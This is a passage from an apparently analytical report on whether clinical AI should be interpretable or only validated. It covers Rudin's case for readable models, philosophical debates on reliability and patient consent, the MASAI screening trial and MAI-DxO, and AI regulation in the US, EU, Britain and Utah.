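Rudin also points out that people who use a model often have relevant information that its database lacks. Suppose a black box gives a woman a 20% risk of breast cancer, and her doctor knows that her sister had the disease, which in this invented example doubles the odds. Her risk is 33% if the model left out family history, but still 20% if the model included it, in which case a doctor who raises the figure counts the sister twice. The doctor could find out which is true from a list of the model's inputs, but couldn't work out from that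 list how far to adjust for a genetic test when the model already includes family history.

Long lists of inputs also make clerical errors more likely. American courts use COMPAS, a secret scoring system with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

### Whether readable models lose accuracy

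Many developers accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to perform worse. Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. On court records from Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. In a project to predict New York power grid failures, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. Caruana's readable pneumonia model also performed about as well as less readable ones.

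Software can search for short models directly. One of the methods Rudin describes looks for the model with the lowest value of:

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of conditions

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each condition. If λ is 0.01, an extra condition must remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth adding. A tree with 5 conditions and 12% errors scores 0.17, while one with 25 conditions and 10% errors scores 0.35, so the software picks the smaller tree. Finding the best model is computationally hard because there are so many candidates, but Rudin's group did it in under a minute for the Florida data.

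Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. When data are limited, many models that work in different ways reach nearly the same accuracy. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set and argues that a large, varied set probably includes a model that people can read, though this isn't guaranteed. But models that are equally accurate on the old data can disagree about individual patients, so they may perform quite differently in a new hospital, and their accuracy on the old data can't show which will perform well there.

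The case is harder to make for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to similar stored examples, then adds up the weighted similarities. That sum is the model's actual calculation. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers built them.

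Identifying birds is a different task from reading mammograms, and the network still learns for itself what counts as similar. A radiologist could see which stored image a patch of lung resembled without knowing whether the network had matched the tissue or the scanner's grey tones. Free text is also difficult. The New York project used repair notes, but predicting cable failures from notes is a much narrower task than diagnosing a patient from a written history.

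Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that requires whoever deploys the black box to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that few black boxes would meet that requirement. One reason is that nobody can search every possible model. Rudin's weaker proposal, that developers report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, is much easier to carry out. Following it would have provided the comparison with interpretable methods that is still missing for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model.

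Both proposals would cost companies money, because a firm would struggle to charge per use for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

Neither proposal would show whether a model works in the hospital that buys it. Version 1 of Epic's model was a logistic regression, which is a readable type of model, and it still failed in Michigan. Once a hospital discovers that a model has failed, being able to read it gives the hospital a better chance of finding out why and repairing it.

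### Proof of reliability instead of reasons

Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe the philosopher Alex London's opposing view that accuracy should come before explanations. He argues that doctors often treat patients successfully without knowing why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

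Treatments based on convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed that taking more would keep the cancer from returning. That explanation would have satisfied a doctor who asked for a good reason to operate, but trials eventually proved it false.

On this view, the asthma rule is also an argument for testing, because nobody had tested the pneumonia model for deciding which patients could go home. But the Pittsburgh team found the error by reading the rules, without putting patients at risk.

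Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the demand for reliability a more exact form, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from a black box if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does:

- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects the problem or a quirk of the model
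- a record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma reject the idea that an explanation could give a doctor reason to trust a black box. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to post-hoc methods, but it doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, because a readable model needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent about transparency, saying that their account does not require it but later calling it necessary, though insufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

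Durán and Jongsma's account has a more serious problem when a system is used in a new hospital, because past success supports trust in the next result only if the next patients and their data resemble the earlier ones. They acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions, and mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology performed differently in Copenhagen than in New York. A doctor in Copenhagen would therefore need evidence of how well the system works there.

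They also accept that a model's reliability alone doesn't settle what a doctor should do. If a dependable model predicts that a premature baby may develop sepsis, two doctors trying to keep the baby safe may still disagree. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. One is that a doctor can trust a result without being justified in acting on it.

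### How far a model resembles a drug

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses "Validation View" for the claim that a doctor may rely on a black-box model once it has met the standards for drugs and devices. Supporters of this view argue that if a randomised trial is enough to justify using a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, it should be enough to justify using a model.

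The comparison holds for the trial itself. A randomised trial measures what happens to patients, so it can reveal a benefit or harm that no one can explain. But very few models have been tested in one, and a good AUROC on old records does not show whether using a model helps patients.

Drugs and models differ after the trial. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, and it acts on bodies that work in much the same way. A model's inputs depend on scanners, laboratory tests, billing codes and when doctors order tests, all of which differ between hospitals and change over time. Even if the model is identical, a much smaller share of its alerts can be correct where the disease is less common. New record-keeping software can also make a model too unreliable to use, though it would not be a reason to repeat a drug trial.

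Antibiotics can lose their effect as bacteria become resistant, and hospitals detect this by testing samples from their own patients. They don't need a fuller account of how the antibiotic works to do so. Local validation of a model is the same kind of check, so antibiotics are a better comparison than aspirin.

Knowing a drug's mechanism is still useful. Doctors who know that the kidneys clear a drug can lower the dose for someone with kidney failure, even if the trial included no such patients. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a sepsis model relies on lactate orders can predict trouble in a hospital that orders the test for everyone. Explanations are most valuable where nobody has tested the model yet. A hospital depends on them less if it can test the model on its own patients without showing clinicians its predictions.

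### Explanations that reassure

Some supporters of validation think current explanations do harm. Holm cites Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who caution against using post-hoc explanations to justify individual predictions and want thorough testing in many populations instead. Other critics whom Holm quotes object that such explanations may have no causal connection to the prediction, so they give a false impression of understanding the model.

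A heat map shows which areas of an image mattered but not why. Holm calls this the "interpretability gap". Radiologists are likely to fill it by assuming that the model responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves. Rudin uses a photograph of a husky to show how little a map can convey. The map of evidence for "husky" looked essentially the same as the map of evidence for "flute".

Rudin and Ghassemi's group agree that post-hoc explanations are weak but disagree about what should replace them. A hospital can often use the readable model Rudin wants for a table of blood results, but may have to rely on testing for a mammogram. A rule that merely required some explanation would satisfy neither side, because a developer could comply by attaching one that doesn't accurately reflect how the model works.

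Holm defends explanations with an analogy from physics. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. An explanation of a model could also be useful despite being inexact. But physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, such as at very high pressure, and nobody can give a doctor similar limits for a heat map. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of a tested scientific model, and argues only that it is too early to assume they never will.

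Experiments on doctors so far support the critics of requiring explanations for decisions about single patients. Written reasons made wrong advice more persuasive to students and lay people, and heat maps did little to stop a biased model from misleading clinicians, even when they plainly showed the bias. Explanations have been more useful to developers looking for repeated faults.

### What doctors owe their patients

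A doctor who recommends a treatment has to be able to justify it to the patient, and sometimes to colleagues or a regulator. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) argues that doctors can't do this when a model gives a recommendation without an explanation, and that the patient then lacks enough information to give informed consent. The recommendation may also contain an unstated value judgement. For instance, a model might recommend the chemotherapy that adds the most months of life when the patient would choose fewer months with milder side effects.

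The conflict sharpens as models become more accurate. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems surpass doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to follow their recommendations. Holm takes up their example of a black box that recommends a double mastectomy for a cancer patient. The surgeon can tell her about the side effects and the system's track record, but not why it ranked this operation above a smaller one. Holm thinks this is too little information for a decision that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

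Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is that the system offers a single option, not that it is opaque. If it listed several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, doctor and patient could choose among them according to the patient's values. The doctor would need to explain what each treatment involves, but not how the algorithm ranked them.

This answers much of the objection. The patient needs to know how likely the cancer is to return after each operation and how certain that estimate is, which a well-tested black box could provide. She also needs to know whether the ranking puts length of life first, and the developer can tell her that without explaining the calculation. The reply is weaker when the surgeon would normally have advised the smaller operation. Without knowing which facts about this patient led to different advice, the surgeon can't easily tell whether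 the model has picked up something important or made a mistake.

Holm limits the claim to shared decisions and accepts that a tested result may be enough elsewhere. Duke's doctors start much the same treatment whatever the cause of a patient's sepsis, so they need reasons less than a surgeon discussing a mastectomy does.

Opacity could also make it unfair to blame a doctor for a model's mistake. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for MRI scans without fully understanding the scanner. They add that people can't fully inspect human decisions either, so it may be unreasonable to hold machines to a higher standard. But it is fair to hold a doctor responsible for a tool only if someone has established when it fails. If a model's accuracy varies from place to place, that requires local testing, and a hospital that skipped it would deserve more of the blame than the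 doctor.

A patient who wants to contest a decision has different needs. If her record wrongly lists a heart attack, she needs to see the entry, have it corrected and learn whether the correction changes the result. Staff can check this even with a black box by rerunning it on the corrected record. An explanation would help her find which of many entries is worth disputing, and with a short, readable model she could check the arithmetic herself.

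Mattioli and Pelillo cite critics of London's view who set a much higher standard. Boge and Mosig want medical explanations to be causal hypotheses that researchers can test and possibly refute. A heat map or list of SHAP shares doesn't meet that standard, because it describes the model and not the disease. Mattioli and Pelillo would match the explanation to the task. They think that a list of influential factors may be enough to tell a patient about a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires explaining what it would change.

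### A randomised trial of breast screening

The best evidence for an opaque system comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system sorted mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

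The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if its interval cancer rate was unlikely to be more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, but sensitivity rose by more than chance would easily explain, and the radiologists had less reading to do.

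MASAI shows that a hospital programme can safely use an AI system whose outputs it cannot explain. It did not test whether explanations would have helped, or whether an interpretable model could have matched the AI. Radiologists read every mammogram, so the result applies to radiologists working with the AI, not to the AI alone.

The trial is much less informative about screening programmes elsewhere. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would be no saving from replacing two readers with one. Other machines and populations could also change the accuracy. The mammography model that Tsue and colleagues tested had learned to exploit differences between American and British images, and MASAI can't rule out a similar weakness that happened to do no harm in Sweden. Even in Sweden, the trial's results might not hold for a new version of the software.

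### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a far larger lead over doctors, but the evidence is of a different kind. The system runs several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, proposing and debating diagnoses and weighing the value of each further test against its price. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early report of the work, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises in which the AI or doctor decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

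In that first version, the AI was right in 85.5% of cases and the 21 doctors in 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the doctors had been unable to use textbooks or consult colleagues. The version published in Science in October 2026 partly addressed this objection. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the AI's accuracy as 83%, compared with 22% for generalist doctors without reference materials and 36% for those with textbooks and internet searches. Access to reference materials therefore narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

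The doctors in the comparison were generalists, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The benchmark also can't measure how often the system would order unnecessary tests for people with ordinary illnesses, because its very hard cases include few such people. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

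A high score on two sets of cases is some evidence that the system isn't tied to one source of data. But someone had already gathered the findings in those cases. In a new hospital, the AI would depend on what patients happen to mention, how staff write their notes and whether a colleague has already recorded the wrong diagnosis. The underlying models also change. In the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) says that stronger language models accounted for much of the improvement and that the best results came from using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that switched to a newer model would be using a system the study did not test.

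A doctor can read the agents' debate, but the written reasons may leave out what actually decided the answer. Such omissions matter less for many diagnoses than for risk scores. If the system suggests a rare infection, the laboratory can test for the organism, and a positive result supports the diagnosis however the AI reached it. A low pneumonia risk score for a patient with asthma cannot be checked this way, because the doctor would learn that it was wrong only after sending the patient home.

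### The cost of refusing an accurate black box

MASAI's results can be used to estimate roughly what patients lose when a hospital rejects an AI system because it can't explain its outputs. Each group had about 53,000 women. Going by the rates in the table, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A similar Swedish programme that rejected the AI would therefore miss roughly 76 cancers at that round of screening.

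The harm from missing these 76 cancers is harder to estimate. Only about 11 of them correspond to fewer interval cancers, and that difference could be due to chance. Doctors might have found many of the others at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. But harmless tumours are unlikely to account for the whole gain in sensitivity, because it came from invasive cancers and not from those still confined to where they began.

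A model's benefit depends on whether doctors act on its results as well as on its accuracy. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cases and a readable one detects 85. If doctors act on 70% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 80% of the readable model's, the opaque model helps 63 patients and the readable one helps 68. The experiments with post-hoc explanations give little reason to expect doctors to respond so differently, but few of them tested models that were readable to begin with.

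The harm from refusing a black box also depends on who would make the diagnosis instead. If MAI-DxO's lead over generalists carried over to real patients, refusing to use it would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases that a generalist handled alone. The loss would be smaller, and might be zero, if a team of specialists saw the patient. A remote hospital with no specialists therefore has the most to gain from an accurate black box, but it probably also has the fewest staff who could test one on its own patients.

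## What regulators ask for

Regulators can ask for reasons for each output of a black-box model, information about how the developer built and tested it, or proof that it works. Those in the United States, the European Union and Britain mostly ask for information about development and testing, and for some proof. Very few of their rules require reasons for individual outputs.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Status in December 2026 |
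|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Advice whose basis a clinician can review | In force, with new guidance since January |
| FDA clearance of AI devices | Evidence of safety and performance | In force |
| US health-records rule | 31 facts about each predictive tool | In force until 28 December, then repealed |
| EU data protection law | Information about the logic of solely automated decisions | In force |
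| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Output that users can interpret, human oversight, accuracy | Postponed to August 2028 for medical devices |
| British device rules | Evidence of safety and performance, monitoring after sale | In force, with wider reform under way |

### Advice that a doctor can check

American law comes closest to requiring explanations in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts decision-support software from FDA regulation if it meets four conditions. The software can't analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG, so every model that reads scans remains a medical device. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a clinician's decision without replacing it. The clinician must also be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so as not to rely mainly on them.

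A black box that fails this test can still be sold, but the company must go through the FDA first. Software that meets all four conditions can skip the agency, so in effect a doctor's ability to check the advice replaces an official check that the software works. If the FDA had not considered the decision to admit a patient too urgent, software that printed the Pittsburgh pneumonia rules, including the asthma rule, might have qualified, leaving doctors as the only safeguard.

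*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, gives the FDA's current interpretation. It replaced a version from 6 January, which the FDA had issued without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger call skipping that step unusual for changes of this size, and quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

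The guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) treats the "basis" of a recommendation largely as a set of facts about the software. Developers should explain their general method, which may be machine learning, in plain language. They should describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it resembles their own patients, and report the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the software is untested or unreliable. The software should also flag problems with each patient's data, such as missing inputs.

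The FDA adds that clinicians will find it helpful to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, but it names no explanation method and lets developers satisfy the law in other ways. So a company could argue that a black box with good enough documentation qualifies, though it's unclear from the guidance whether the FDA would agree.

The FDA does not exempt software that supports urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and automation bias gets worse under pressure. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*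 (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

Sepsis alerts are meant to prompt treatment within hours, and the FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a medical device. Yet hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model without FDA clearance. The agency first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis, in April 2024. The law had a category for Epic's model, but the model escaped review because nobody enforced the FDA's view of the law.

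### What a device has to prove

Most AI devices reach the American market after the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA expects evidence that the product performs as intended, but it does not refuse a device simply because nobody can explain its outputs.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint transparency principles for machine learning devices. They define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic, so explaining the logic is optional. The principles also encourage companies to tell users about known biases, gaps in the data and situations in which the device may fail. These recommendations are not legally binding.

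The FDA can ask for strong evidence when a model works with little supervision from clinicians. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI to give a screening result for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the photograph. The company had tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, where it correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. IDx-DR outputs an instruction to refer the patient to a specialist or to screen again in a year, without giving reasons. The agency accepted the lack of reasons because the trial had used new patients in the kind of clinic that would buy the product.

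A cleared model normally stays unchanged, because a significant change requires another submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for later changes in advance. The company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. For example, a maker of X-ray software might plan to retrain its model on images from a new type of scanner and release the result only if the AUROC on a fixed test set stayed above 0.85. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make that change without another submission.

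The FDA's guidance on these plans allows changes for a single hospital as well as for all customers. A company could use a plan to retrain a model locally, as Epic does with version 2 of its sepsis model. Retraining would help with distribution shift, but a plan covers only the changes a company chooses to make. It does not require anyone to check whether the unchanged model works in a hospital that has just bought it.

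### Published tests of cleared devices

Few cleared devices have public evidence as good as IDx-DR's. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective tests, which use existing data. The summaries for 93 devices reported no test at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, which was one or two in 12 of them.

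Later reviews found much the same. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices. Only 41 of these studies were prospective, meaning researchers recruited patients and then followed the model's results, and only 12 were randomised. Fewer than a third gave separate data for men and women. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues report that 226 of 521 devices (43%) had no published clinical validation.

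Companies may have given the FDA evidence that the summaries leave out, so the figures measure what a hospital can find out before it buys and aren't a reliable record of what the agency saw. But unpublished evidence is of little use to a hospital, which can't compare its patients, scanners and disease rates with those in a test it has never seen.

Testing a model at several hospitals can still miss its reliance on a shortcut if the company pools the results, as Zech's pneumonia experiments showed. A useful summary would give a separate score for each hospital, preferably including one that supplied no training data.

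### The American rule on model facts

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), did require developers to give hospitals this kind of information. ONC certifies health-records software, and The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified products. The US health department announced ONC's rule on algorithm transparency in December 2023 (HHS, 2023). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records software.

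From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, these facts covered who built and funded the tool, who it was for, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. People called the result a "model card". In a February letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

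None of the 31 facts explains a particular patient's score, but several would have been useful to a hospital considering version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. A card would have shown that the training data came from three health systems, and it should have made clear that the model predicted sepsis as recorded in hospital billing. These facts would have given a careful reader reason to test the model locally, though the card could not have shown how poorly the model would perform in Michigan.

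ONC has now abolished the model card requirement. In its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC planned to "fully remove" the cards and drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. One reason, which Healthcare Dive quotes, was that ONC knew of no public evidence that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. The requirement was less than a year old when ONC made the proposal, which left very little time for such evidence to appear.

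The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removed the cards but kept many of the other criteria. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the rule by Congress's auditors, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that the rule also ends federal certification audits of how developers monitor models for declining accuracy. American physicians had ranked monitoring after release second among the regulatory actions that would increase their trust.

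ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination already dealt with the safety of algorithms. Most commenters opposed the proposal. As Nonalgorithmic notes, some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and supervise software, not for clinicians. That seems right, since clinicians don't choose a sepsis model at the bedside. The FDA is also a poor substitute for the cards when it doesn't review a tool. Hospitals can still write the 31 facts into their contracts, though small hospitals have less power than large ones to make a supplier agree.

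### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. When an organisation does make such a decision, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers have argued for years over whether the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi said it does not. They pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017)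 that the information the regulation requires about the logic of such decisions is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with those who favour explanations. An Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can do that with a black box, so the judgment does not require an interpretable model.

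The rule has had much less effect in medicine. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) observes that most clinical AI falls outside it because a clinician formally makes the decision. The human oversight that protects patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. However, in December 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient might argue the same about a risk score that doctors almost always follow, although that case concerned loans.

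### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, stress that the Act doesn't prescribe saliency maps, SHAP or any other method. A developer might comply by providing good instructions and accuracy figures.

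The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. The power to override is weak protection by itself. In Jabbour's experiment, biased models misled clinicians who were free to override them.

The Act also contains an explicit right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision. The right applies only to systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare. Ankolekar reads it more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations. Software that reads scans is high-risk because it is a medical device, but it isn't on the list, so a patient could have a stronger claim to an explanation of her place in the emergency queue than of her cancer diagnosis.

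Ankolekar also notes that neither European law defines a meaningful explanation, and suggests that patients need to know what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are. A developer or hospital could supply the first three even for a complete black box, and the doctor can supply the alternatives.

The Act's most useful provision for a new hospital requires developers to use data that take account of the geographical and functional setting in which they intend the system to work. If regulators enforced this strictly, a company that sold a model to district hospitals could not rely entirely on data from a research centre. But none of the Act's duties yet binds the makers of AI medical devices. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the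 listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for devices. Until then, AI devices need only meet Europe's general device rules, which require clinical evidence and monitoring after sale.

### Britain

British law also restricts solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits for many purposes but kept stricter ones for sensitive data, including health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the restrictions might still apply when a doctor merely clicks "accept" on a model's output.

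The MHRA treats diagnostic AI as a medical device and has no general ban on opaque models. Its reform programme includes Glass Box, a project on interpretability that considers how people's understanding of a model affects its safety. The MHRA therefore wants explanation as a means to safe use.

The MHRA has put at least as much effort into overseeing products after they go on sale. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators try out ways of testing new products. One of its first projects was a service that monitors models for falling performance across hospitals, which is directly relevant to distribution shift, but the scheme covers only a handful of products. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise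 it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that relies on evidence gathered while the AI is in use. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the state had allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

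At each stage the physician judges whether the prescription was right, and can do this without knowing how the AI chose it. How much the checks can reveal depends on how common unsafe prescriptions are. The table assumes that physicians recognise every unsafe prescription they see.

| Unsafe prescriptions | Chance that the first 100 patients include one | Chance that the first 500 do |
|---|---|---|
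| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The pilot would therefore expose a common fault quickly but would probably miss a rare one. The short list of drugs limits the damage from rare errors. Physicians may also become less attentive after approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row. From the 101st patient onwards, they find mistakes only after the AI has prescribed.

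The weekly sample matters most if the patients change. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the share of unsafe ones rises from 1% to 5%. The chance of finding at least one in a given week goes from 18% to 64%, so they would probably notice within two or three weeks. A test before launch could not detect that change.

The same scheme would have revealed the poor performance of Epic's first sepsis model within the first 500 hospital stays, provided physicians reviewed every patient and not only those with an alert. At Michigan's rates, about 33 of those stays would involve sepsis, and the model would miss 22 of them. It would raise about 91 alerts, of which 11 would be correct.

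However, reviewers' records need careful reading. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This is not an error rate if the system was supposed to pass doubtful requests to people, but without the records nobody outside the pilot could have asked whether it was one.

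### How much regulators have resisted black boxes

The FDA has authorised 1,357 AI devices, most of them for radiology, where neural networks are the usual method. This suggests that regulators have not held back opaque models. The agency does not publish a list of the devices it turns away, so the total doesn't show how many companies failed or gave up. But the FDA's published rules give it no reason to reject a model for opacity alone, and Utah has gone further by letting an AI prescribe.

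Regulators have been more cautious about letting models act alone. The American exemption, the European data protection law and the AI Act all depend on a clinician who can disagree with the software. This assumes that clinicians will notice the software's errors, but experiments show that they often miss them.

These rules do not reliably protect against a model that fails in a new hospital. FDA clearance might catch such a model if the company had tested it at several outside sites and reported each site's results separately, but the public summaries rarely show that this happened. Model cards could have shown a hospital that its patients differed from the training data, but they disappear on 28 December. Monitoring under European and British rules could reveal a failure after it had begun to affect patients. No rule described here requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients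 before using it, and many American hospitals skip that step.
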